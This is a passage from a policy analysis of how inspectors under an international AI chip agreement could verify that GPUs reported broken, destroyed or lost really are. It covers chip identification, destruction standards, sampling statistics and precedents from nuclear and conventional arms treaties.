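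An agreement could also make owners store dead chips and destroy them only once they were obsolete, an alternative that the 2023 paper mentions. Inspectors would not have to watch the destruction so closely, but owners would keep a growing stock of GPUs that they might be able to repair if the agreement collapsed. Waiting for obsolescence also gives little protection against buyers who cannot lawfully get newer chips, as the Chinese trade in repaired A100s shows.

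### Identifying a chip that will not start

A holder that reports a working GPU broken in order to keep it has to hand over something else in its place. The most convincing substitute is a broken GPU of the same model, which might have failed before the register began or come from a scrap dealer in a country outside the agreement. It would pass every test of whether it was genuine and broken, so inspectors could catch the swap only by identifying the individual GPU.

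Serial numbers are the simplest way to identify a chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors cataloguing chip identifiers and comparing them with declared inventories. A GPU can carry numbers on a label, on its circuit board, on the package that holds the die and memory, and in a small memory chip that software reads. The printed and engraved numbers remain readable when the GPU fails. But labels come off, as the Super Micro case illustrated, and counterfeiters have long ground the markings off chip packages and engraved new ones. Legitimate repairs can also cause confusion, because moving a package to another board separates the package's number from the original board's. The register should record both and treat the package's number as the chip's identity.

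A key stored in the chip is much harder to copy. The manufacturer sets this secret number inside the die, and the chip uses it to sign a random message from the inspector without revealing it. The inspector checks the signature against a matching public number in the register. Scher and Thiergart worry that somebody might extract the key from a chip that reports its own location and fake the reports. A dummy with an extracted key could likewise answer an inspector in place of a hidden GPU. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, judged that commercial security features are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It estimated that leading firms could close the gap with 18 months to four years of work.

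Whether inspectors can use the key on a broken GPU depends on the fault. A GPU that has run out of spare memory rows can probably still sign a message. One with a burnt-out power circuit cannot, although a laboratory could move its package to a working board and try again. A GPU with a cracked die cannot sign at all, nor can one whose tamper response has erased its keys. A dishonest holder could also damage a substitute chip on purpose so that inspectors could not test it. Inspectors should therefore treat a valid signature as good evidence and draw no conclusion from a missing one.

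Physical fingerprints rely on differences that no manufacturer can reproduce at will. One kind, the physical unclonable function, uses tiny variations between transistors that make each chip respond differently to an electrical signal. It needs a working circuit, so it fails in the same cases as a stored key. The other kind is visual and uses the grain and small flaws that a microscope shows on the package's surface, along with the exact positions of the solder and tiny components around it. These features remain on a GPU that no longer works, unless the fault has burned the package.

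Visual fingerprints work only if somebody photographed the chip while its identity was certain, ideally at the factory. Storing the pictures would be easy, since images of 15 million chips at ten megabytes each would fill about ten large hard drives. Photographing chips already in service would be much harder, because a technician would have to shut down each GPU and remove its heatsink. Those chips might get their first photograph only at a repair or an inspection. The method would also need trials on GPUs that had spent years under a heatsink and thermal paste, since handling and cleaning alter a chip's surface.

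| Means of identification | Does it work if the chip cannot power on? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or engraved number | Yes | Easy to move or forge |
| Number stored on the board | Sometimes, if a reader can reach the memory chip directly | Identifies the board, not the die |
| Key stored in the die | No | Somebody may extract the key |
| Electrical fingerprint | No | Needs a working circuit and an earlier reading |
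| Visual fingerprint | Yes, unless heat has destroyed the surface | Needs an earlier photograph |

For GPUs now in use, inspectors would mostly have to rely on engraved numbers and the occasional signature. Tamper-evident packaging would make the numbers more reliable, because altering them would leave traces. CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, though it would still want a way to track who owns each chip.

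### What an examination has to show

Inspectors do not have to prove that the GPU is broken. As under START, an owner gains nothing by reporting a working item as broken, because it must then destroy the item. The examination only needs to show that the object is a real GPU of the model listed in the register, with its valuable parts still inside.

This limits the value of electrical tests. An inspector can put the GPU in a working server and see whether it starts, or measure the resistance of its power circuits to find a short. Neither test can show that the GPU is beyond repair. A holder can also make a working GPU look dead by removing one small component or loading faulty software. The tests are still useful for getting a signature from the chip and for collecting the data needed to estimate a normal failure rate.

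Looking under the heatsink is quick and tells an inspector more, because the die and memory stacks on many AI accelerators are then visible from above. But a cheat could use dummy blocks that pass for memory at a glance. On the 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's H100, for example, only five of the six blocks around the die are working memory, and the sixth is a blank that supports the package.

An X-ray can distinguish a real memory stack from a blank. Copper and solder absorb many more X-rays than silicon does, and a real stack has thousands of fine copper columns running through its layers, while a blank has none. The same image would show the dense grid of solder connections beneath the die. A three-dimensional scan shows the layers more clearly than a single image but takes far longer.

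An X-ray would not detect some swaps. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market from the same silicon design as the H100, with slower links between chips. A holder might present a dead H800 as an H100 if the agreement counted the two differently. START had a similar problem with bombers that looked alike but counted as different numbers of warheads. For GPUs, inspectors would have to rely on the package markings or, if the chip still responded, on the settings stored inside it.

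In the remaining test, a technician dissolves or grinds away the chip's packaging and compares the circuits with those of a chip known to be genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a harder version of this comparison among the open research problems. It involves checking a scanned chip layout against the designer's own description to find hidden circuits. An inspector of dead GPUs would only need to confirm that the die was the right product, and a match with a known sample at modest magnification would probably be enough.

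Laboratories that screen parts for aircraft and weapons makers have used all these methods for years to find counterfeit chips. They typically start with the cheap tests that leave the part intact, and open only a few parts from each lot because opening ruins them. Their experience is a good guide to which tests to use and in what order, but a poor guide to how often the tests fail, since a laboratory seldom learns about the fakes it passed. Counterfeiters also mostly sell old or relabelled parts to strangers for profit, whereas a government trying to hide several thousand GPUs could afford much better fakes. There is no public figure for how often an inspector would miss them.

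Time and cost are easier to bound. A look under the heatsink and a single X-ray image should take minutes, a three-dimensional scan perhaps hours, and opening and photographing a package most of a working day. If the quick checks took half an hour per GPU, examining 150,000 dead GPUs a year would take 75,000 hours, the work of about 45 full-time technicians worldwide. Opening them all would take several hundred technicians, so inspectors would open only a sample. They would also have an advantage over laboratories that test for counterfeits, because the owner is about to lose the GPU anyway and has no reason to object if inspectors ruin it.

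### Destroying the parts that matter

The die and the memory stacks of a GPU are the equivalents of the missile parts that START required owners to destroy. The owner can reuse the heatsink, the casing and the surrounding server, which are ordinary goods.

Circuit boards are a harder case because a workshop can move a die from a damaged board to a sound one. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid salvage of any component unless its technical body allowed it. The draft would also monitor the production of memory, dies and finished chips, and a trade in salvaged parts would weaken this monitoring. Under a simple ceiling on chips, owners could keep the boards with little risk, since any die they mounted on one would already be in the register.

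Silicon is brittle and a broken die cannot be reassembled, so a single crack across it normally ruins it. But some newer accelerators consist of several smaller dies in one package. AMD's MI300 series has up to eight compute dies, and a cut between two of them could leave both intact. The rule should therefore require damage to every die and every memory stack.

How well shredding destroys a chip depends on the size of the pieces. An H100 die measures roughly 26 by 31 millimetres, and a memory stack is about a centimetre across. Shredding to two-centimetre pieces would break the die but might leave some memory stacks whole. Shredding to five-millimetre pieces would break the die into about 30 fragments and leave no stack intact. Crushing the chip in a press also works if someone removes the heatsink first, since the thick metal can shield the parts beneath it.

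Governments already publish standards for destroying electronics, but they wrote them to protect data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues the best-known American guidance. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a public draft of July 2025, defined five ways to destroy a storage device:

- Disintegration breaks it into tiny parts, for instance with acid.
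- Incineration burns it to ash.
- Melting turns it to liquid.
- Pulverising grinds it to powder.
- Shredding cuts or tears it into small particles.

The draft counted a device as destroyed only if nobody could recover the data with the best laboratory techniques. It warned that cutting a device, or shooting a hole through it, might leave some data readable. It advised against shredding and pulverising for anything but the least sensitive data, because storage is now so dense that a small fragment can hold a lot of data.

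The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in September 2025, leaves out most of the earlier technical detail. For everything except the erasure of encryption keys, it refers users to a standard of the engineering association IEEE, to the specifications of the National Security Agency (NSA), or to another standard that their organisation has approved.

In *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), the NSA told users to disintegrate solid-state devices, including random access memory and some programmable chips, into particles with edges of about 2 millimetres, or to incinerate them. That edition is no longer current, but *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026) still has a section on solid-state devices. The NSA invites users to submit information about devices the manual does not cover, so an American agency could ask for a ruling on AI accelerators.

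None of this guidance covers how to prove to a rival that a processor will never calculate again. A chip agreement could be less strict about fragments, because a piece of a die is harmless even if somebody could read a few bits from it. But it would have to be stricter about wiping, because a wiped GPU can still calculate. NIST accepts methods that wipe a device and leave it usable, which is often the better choice for an owner who cares only about the data.

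Data standards also encourage mixing devices. The 2014 manual recommended destroying solid-state devices in bulk with others, presumably to make the fragments harder to sort. Under a chip agreement, the observers would have to identify and count every GPU before shredding, since nobody could count them afterwards. They could also weigh the batch before and after to check that nothing had been removed.

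Under New START's rule for missile motors, inspectors saw the motors only after the owner had burned them out. This suggests a way to disable chips without an observer present. A data centre could drill through every die and memory stack on a GPU and put the remains back in a sealed store. Inspectors could then visit once a quarter, read the engraved numbers, X-ray anything that looked odd, and send the remains for shredding. Drills are cheap, and a drilled package can still carry its markings. However, a drilled die cannot sign a message, so the holder would have to collect any signature before drilling, on camera.

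Inspectors would save the most effort by visiting only a few depots. At 1,000 GPUs per visit, 150,000 dead chips a year would require 150 visits. The American agency carried out about 200 inspections and escorts a year under the INF Treaty. Organizations with few GPUs would add to the number of visits unless they shipped their dead GPUs to a shared depot.

### Returns to the maker

Customers already return many dead GPUs to their maker under warranty. The maker knows what the chip should look like, has its production records, and can test it on equipment no inspector could match. It also has a commercial reason to check that a customer claiming a replacement has returned the right GPU.

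Makers' returns processes could provide much of the identification and examination, and an agreement could let holders send a broken GPU to its maker instead of the depot. The register should then transfer the entry to the maker rather than close it, because the maker may repair the GPU and ship it to somebody else.

Returns cannot replace inspection. The owner of a GPU that is out of warranty has little reason to send it back. A maker is also subject to its own government, so Beijing would be as reluctant to accept Nvidia's word about American GPUs as Washington would be to accept Huawei's about Chinese ones. Each side might let the other station inspectors at its return centres, as the INF Treaty did at a missile factory gate, or let them open a random sample of returned packages before repair. Even without inspectors there, the maker's list of returns would be a useful second record. If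 a company reported 300 dead GPUs as returned and the maker had received 240, the other 60 would need explaining.

### How many chips to check

Opening packages is slow, so inspectors need to know how few they can open. Suppose a fraction f of the GPUs in a batch are false, meaning that they are dummies, substitutes or missing. If inspectors choose n GPUs at random, the probability that all of them are genuine is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false one is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

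If 5 percent of the batch is false, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false item, since the chance that every check misses is 0.95^59, or about 0.049. If the false share is f, inspectors need log(1 − p) / log(1 − f) checks, rounded up, to catch at least one with probability p.

| Share of the batch that is false | Checks for a 95 percent chance | Checks for a 99 percent chance |
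|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 14 | 21 |
| 10 percent | 29 | 44 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 90 |
| 2 percent | 149 | 228 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |

The formula does not include batch size, so 59 checks work as well when 50 of 1,000 GPUs are false as when 5,000 of 100,000 are. Checks also add up over time. If a company clears its store every month and inspectors open five packages each time, they will have opened 60 in a year and will probably have caught the company if it fakes 5 percent of every batch.

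Checking chips reported broken takes far fewer inspections than searching for missing ones among all the chips in the world. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* applies the same formula to working chips, assuming a future stock of 2.5 billion and a violation that needs 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of finding one involved in the violation. False reports of failure are easier to find because they make up a far larger share of a much shorter list. If 16,000 false reports, enough to hide a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3, were mixed with 150,000 true ones, nearly 10 percent of the list would be false. Thirty random checks would then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

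These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Inspectors choose at random, after the holder has sealed the whole batch. If the holder can guess which GPUs they will pick, or choose them itself, the formula does not apply.
- A GPU that the holder fails to produce counts as false. Otherwise a cheat would simply lose the awkward ones.
- The examination always recognises a false GPU. If it misses half of them, inspectors need 119 checks instead of 59 to have the same chance at 5 percent.
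- It never condemns a genuine one. If it wrongly rejected 1 percent of genuine GPUs, an entirely honest company would have a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks.
- Each choice is independent of the others. Real inspectors would not open the same package twice, which makes their chances slightly better than the formula gives. In a batch of 100 GPUs with five false ones, 45 checks are enough.

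Sampling saves little work with small holders. If a university reports 20 dead GPUs in a year and one of the reports is false, inspectors would have to check 19 of the 20 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. They might as well check all 20, or accept that one hidden GPU does not matter.

The false alarms are a more serious problem, because an accusation between governments is damaging and hard to withdraw. One failed check should lead to a second examination by a different laboratory, and then to a larger sample from the same batch. The larger sample is possible only if the rest of the batch still exists, so the holder should keep every GPU sealed until the results are in.

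## Chips that cannot be produced

A GPU can be sealed, identified and destroyed only if its holder can produce it. Some holders will say they cannot, because the chips burned, thieves took them, a carrier lost them, or staff scrapped them long ago. A holder that wanted to keep working chips would make one of these claims rather than report the chips broken, because it would have to hand over broken chips. Stricter rules for broken chips will therefore lead more cheats to claim that their chips are gone.

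True losses of this kind should be much rarer than failures, so an agreement can be stricter about them. Most dead chips can go to a depot, and only the few that never arrive need to be covered by a rule for missing chips.

### What each kind of loss leaves behind

A data centre fire should usually leave the chips' dies in the debris, though probably cracked, because silicon melts at about 1,414°C, hotter than almost any building fire. Heat may destroy the engraved numbers, in which case inspectors might be able to count the dies but not match each one to the register. The owner should have to leave the debris in place until inspectors have seen it or a deadline has passed. A burnt chip would then count as missing only if nobody found its remains.

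A stolen chip still works, so even a truthfully reported theft doesn't reduce the number of working chips in the world. If the thief sells the chip inside the country, that country's computing power doesn't fall either. The parties to the CFE Treaty had the same difficulty with captured tanks.

A lost shipment leaves records with the seller, the carrier, the insurer and the buyer, so a company faking a loss would need several of them to lie. But a chip scrapped years ago may have left only a recycler's invoice with a weight in kilograms.

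| Claim | Accept the owner's word (START) | Cap the credit and demand documents (CFE) | Inspect the place of loss (INF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt | Allows any number of false claims | Limits the gain; fire brigades and insurers write their own reports | Works well if nobody has cleared the debris |
| Stolen | Treats a working chip as gone | Limits the gain; a police report may rest on the owner's account | Shows a broken lock at most |
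| Lost in shipment | Allows any number of false claims | Works fairly well, because several companies hold records | Offers only the warehouses at either end |
| Scrapped earlier | Allows any number of false claims | Limits the gain; invoices seldom list serial numbers | Offers nothing to see |

START's rule of accepting the owner's word about a loss costs almost nothing to run, and no government is known to have abused it. But it applied to small numbers of large weapons whose disappearance other people would notice. Under the same rule, a company could report 5,000 GPUs lost in a warehouse fire and face no further inquiry, so the rule makes sense only for numbers of chips too small to matter.

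The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* let inspectors visit the scene of an accident, which is the best of the three answers for fires. Visits would also help if an owner exaggerated a real fire, because inspectors could compare the debris with the number of servers the hall was supposed to hold. They would still need evidence, such as maintenance logs or electricity use, that the chips were there on the day of the fire.

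Remote inspection is cheaper but easier to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that an owner could stage a video walkthrough or use AI to fake the pictures. It describes in-person visits as effective but so costly that exporters and governments should save them for high-risk cases. Those would include a large fire but not a single server missing from a storeroom.

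### What a cap would allow

CFE's cap suits claims of loss that nobody can check. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* set it at 1.5 percent, which would let a company with 100,000 chips write off 1,500. But CFE's figure covered the whole 40-month reduction period. If an agreement on chips applied the same percentage every year, the company could write off 7,500 chips in five years. If it had kept those chips and also bought replacements, it could own 107,500 chips while declaring 100,000.

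| Cap for a holder of 100,000 chips | Average credit per year | Credit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent every year | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 1.5 percent every 40 months | 450 | 2,250 |
| 1.5 percent every five years | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 percent every year | 100 | 500 |

A yearly cap of 1.5 percent would let holders of 15 million chips write off 225,000 a year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. Carelessly copying the cap from CFE could therefore let holders hide more chips than the estimated number smuggled to China that year.

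Holders may use their whole allowance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political conditions of an agreement. On similar assumptions, negotiators should assume that a rival may have hidden as many chips as the cap allows, and decide whether they could accept that number.

A cap hurts honest owners most when they lose many chips at once. If a company with a five-year allowance of 500 GPUs lost 4,000 in a fire, it would get credit for only an eighth of them. The remedy is to apply the cap only to chips without remains. If the company found 3,800 dies in the debris, it would need the allowance for only the other 200. This rule also gives the company a reason to search.

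Small holders have the opposite problem, as they did under CFE. A cap of 1.5 percent would not give a company with 40 chips credit for even one. A minimum per company, like the one CFE set for static displays, would give owners a reason to split one company into fifty. Setting the cap for each country and letting its government divide the credit would be safer, although an honest company might then find that others had used it up.

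Chips scrapped before the agreement began need to be dealt with only once, like CFE's reductions. If the makers' sales records show that a company bought 120,000 chips and it can produce only 116,000, a one-time allowance of 1.5 percent would excuse 1,800 of the missing 4,000. The company would have to document the rest or keep them on its count. Once the rules are in force, an owner can arrange for a witness before shredding a chip, so there is little reason to give credit for chips shredded without one.

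### How nuclear inspectors handle accidental loss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to deal with nuclear material that leaks, burns or disappears. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is its template for inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the template, safeguards on nuclear material end when the agency determines that the material has been used up, diluted until it is useless, or become "practicably irrecoverable", whereas under START the owner decided that a missile was lost.

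The template defines accidental loss as an "irretrievable and inadvertent loss" in an operational accident. It groups accidental loss with theft as an "other loss", which a state can record as a decrease in a facility's inventory. On a plain reading, recording a loss does not by itself end safeguards. If a kilogram of plutonium were stolen, it would come off the facility's books, but the agency would still be entitled to ask about it. The same approach would suit stolen chips, which could move from the owner's account to a separate list of missing chips.

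The state must do several things after a loss:

- The facility's records have to describe what the operator did to find the cause and size of the loss.
- If the loss may exceed an agreed limit, the state has to send a special report "without delay".
- It also has to report if a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible, even if nothing appears to be missing.
- It has to clarify any report when the agency asks.

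The agency can then carry out a special inspection to check the report. It must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to visit places outside the normal inspection arrangements. If they disagree, the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act at once.

Governments pass these duties on to companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *§ 75.36 Special reports* requires the operator of a facility under IAEA safeguards to report immediately by telephone if it loses more nuclear material than its licence allows. An agreement on chips would need a similar national rule, because the companies that own the chips would not be parties to it.

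The template also covers material in transit, which START's accident rule did not address separately. The exporting country stays responsible until the importing country takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. A significant delay alone can require a special report. For chips, the sender could likewise remain responsible until the buyer's staff had scanned every serial number, so that someone would always be accountable for a missing pallet.

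Nuclear material that an accident has made unrecoverable for the time being can be classed as retained waste. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this material stays in storage and under safeguards but is removed from the area's inventory. GPUs under a collapsed building could have a similar status until somebody dug them out.

The IAEA also lets states exempt small amounts, usually up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and similar material. This is well below the eight kilograms it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Rules for chips could include a similar allowance, far smaller than any cluster worth hiding.

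The comparison is limited mainly because the IAEA is a standing body with its own inspectors, and the states that accept this template have agreed to let it judge them. The United States and China would have to create such a body for chips or judge each other's losses themselves.

### Testing for too many losses

A cap limits how much each holder can gain by lying but does not help identify which holders lie. To find them, inspectors can check whether a company loses more chips than chance would explain.

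The first step is to find out how many chips are missing. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* describes the standard calculation, which starts with the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count. Suppose a company starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 8,000 and destroys 3,000 at a depot. It should have 105,000, so if a count finds 104,880, then 120 are missing.

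A small difference is normal at a plant that processes uranium powder, because scales are imprecise. The NRC says the difference should be zero at a facility that holds only separate items, and that any other figure means an item has been lost, diverted or misplaced, or the records are wrong. Chips are separate items, so the company should have to explain each of the 120. The statistical test is an extra check on whether the explanations are too numerous to believe.

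Suppose an honest company of this size loses an average of 100 chips a year, a number chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If the losses are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about the square root of the average, or 10. A year with 120 losses is two standard deviations above the average, and an honest company would lose at least that many in about 3 percent of years. If inspectors flagged every company that lost 120 or more chips, they would flag roughly 30 out of 1,000 honest companies each year.

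The evidence gets stronger over the years because the excess grows faster than chance variation. After five years at 120 losses a year, the company has lost 600 chips against an expected 500. Chance variation in the total has a standard deviation of about 22, so the excess of 100 is about 4.5 standard deviations. An honest company would lose that many chips or more in roughly one in 100,000 such periods.

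| False losses per year, on top of 100 true ones | Standard deviations after one year | Standard deviations after five years | Chips hidden after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 100 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 150 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 250 |

The IAEA also adds up its differences over several accounting periods. The NRC's graded thresholds for its lowest-risk category of uranium could serve as a model. At about 1.7 standard errors plus a fixed quantity, the operator has to investigate and document the cause. At three standard errors, it has to investigate more extensively and normally has to take a new inventory if it cannot explain the difference. For chips, a threshold of three standard errors would wrongly flag only two or three of the 1,000 honest companies in a year.

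The test has two serious weaknesses. First, it cannot detect false losses that fill the gap between a company's true losses and the expected number. If the expected number is 100 chips a year, a careful company that loses only 40 could hide another 60 a year, or 300 over five years, by reporting them as lost, and its losses would look average. The NRC similarly warns that an inventory difference of zero is not evidence that nobody has stolen nuclear material.

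Losses are also not independent, because thieves take whole servers of eight GPUs. If every loss involved eight chips, the standard deviation for an average of 100 chips a year would be about 28 instead of 10. An excess of 20 a year would then be only 1.6 standard deviations after five years, and inspectors would need 40 years to get evidence as strong as five years would give if losses were independent. They could do better by examining the circumstances of each theft than by waiting for the totals.

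### Who sets the expected rate, and what a disaster does to it

A company's own history is the most obvious source for the expected rate, but a company could inflate it by reporting false losses from the start. If the expected rate is 150 chips a year when true losses are 100, the company can hide 50 chips a year indefinitely. An average across many companies is harder to manipulate, though it is unfair to those in places with more crime or worse transport. It also fails if a government tells all its companies to exaggerate their losses.

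Insurers could provide an outside check, since they pay for many stolen and burnt goods and have reason to doubt a suspicious claim. A company that reported 100 expensive GPUs stolen but made no claim would need to explain why, although very large companies may insure themselves. Rival countries would find it easiest to negotiate a single allowed loss rate for both sides. Each government would want a generous rate for itself and a strict one for its rival, but under a common rate, any increase would also benefit the rival. The parties could start with a low rate and revise it as they investigated actual losses.

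A test based on average yearly losses cannot account for disasters. A fire that destroyed 4,000 GPUs would put an honest company hundreds of standard deviations above its expected yearly loss of 100. Worse, including the fire in the average afterwards would let the company lose far more chips in ordinary years without attracting attention. Inspectors should exclude large events from the test and investigate each one separately.

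War makes even that difficult. A government is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to a bombed data centre, and a satellite image can show a burnt roof but not whether anyone had moved the servers the week before. The attacked country also needs replacements. The chips could go on a suspended list, like the IAEA's retained waste, and the country could receive provisional replacements in a monitored facility. Inspectors would search the rubble once they could reach the site. It would be hard to refuse this arrangement to an honest victim, but a war lasting years could leave thousands of chips on the list, much as the war in Karabakh left the CFE's parties with weapons that nobody could check.

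### What should follow an unexplained loss

**Keeping a missing chip on the count** removes the direct gain from lying about a loss. If a company at its limit of 100,000 chips reports 200 missing, it still counts as having 100,000 and cannot add any. Nobody has to accuse it of lying or prove where the chips went. The harm to an honest owner is modest if losses are few. If the same company lost 100 chips a year, they would take up 0.5 percent of its allowance after five years. But a company with a limit of 5,000 that lost 400 chips in a truck robbery would lose 8 percent of its allowance at once.

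Two adjustments would soften this. Entries for missing chips could expire after a set number of years, though not too soon, because repair shops in China keep old chips running. Owners could also earn some credit for reporting losses quickly, as parties to the CFE Treaty did. Otherwise, an honest owner would gain nothing by reporting a loss before inspectors found it.

Continuing to count a missing chip against its owner's total works if the agreement limits the number of chips, but helps much less if it bans certain uses. If the agreement prohibited large training runs, a hidden cluster would be dangerous no matter how many chips were counted against its owner.

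**Denying a replacement** goes further, because it also affects an owner below its limit. A company that may have 100,000 chips but holds only 90,000 could falsely report 200 lost and buy 200 more. If the makers refused to sell it the 200, a false report would leave it worse off. The makers know their customers and could enforce this at the point of sale, provided that makers in every participating country did the same. But it would punish victims of theft twice, and a hospital or university might have no spare chips. Delaying the replacement until the owner had answered inspectors' questions would be fairer than refusing it.

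The agreement could have chipmakers remotely disable any chip reported stolen. A holder that lied about a theft would then lose the use of the chip it was trying to hide. Supporters of location checks point out that owners can remotely disable a stolen iPhone, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. AI chips would need suitable hardware or software for this, and a chip kept offline might never receive the command. A company might also worry that a foreign maker could disable chips that nobody had stolen.

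**Fines** fit easily into national law, and a court can adjust them to the size and care of the company, but the right level is hard to set. Suppose a smuggler would pay $50,000 for a GPU and the authorities catch one false loss report in ten. Even if a caught company also lost the $50,000, the fine would have to exceed $450,000 per chip to make cheating unprofitable on average. Applied to every loss, that fine would charge a company that honestly lost 100 chips a year more than $45 million. Heavy fines should therefore be reserved for proven lies, with small ones for late reports or careless storage. Fines do not work when the government itself wants the chips hidden, because it can return the money.

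**Inspection** is the only one of these consequences that can clear an honest owner. Inspectors may find the servers in the wrong storeroom, or confirm from the carrier's records that a pallet never arrived. The NRC can require an operator with a major unexplained difference in its inventory to shut down the whole plant, clean it out and measure everything again. Shutting down a data centre with 100,000 chips for a full count would anger its customers, so inspectors should begin with records and a sample, and order a full count only if these raise doubts.

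A search may still find nothing, and inspectors can seldom prove that a government has hidden chips. The IAEA's Board can act without such proof, including by reporting to the UN Security Council, if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it and consider how much assurance the other safeguards provide. Chip inspectors could adopt the same standard for large losses, but it would be excessive for one missing server, since an honest owner often cannot prove what happened to it.
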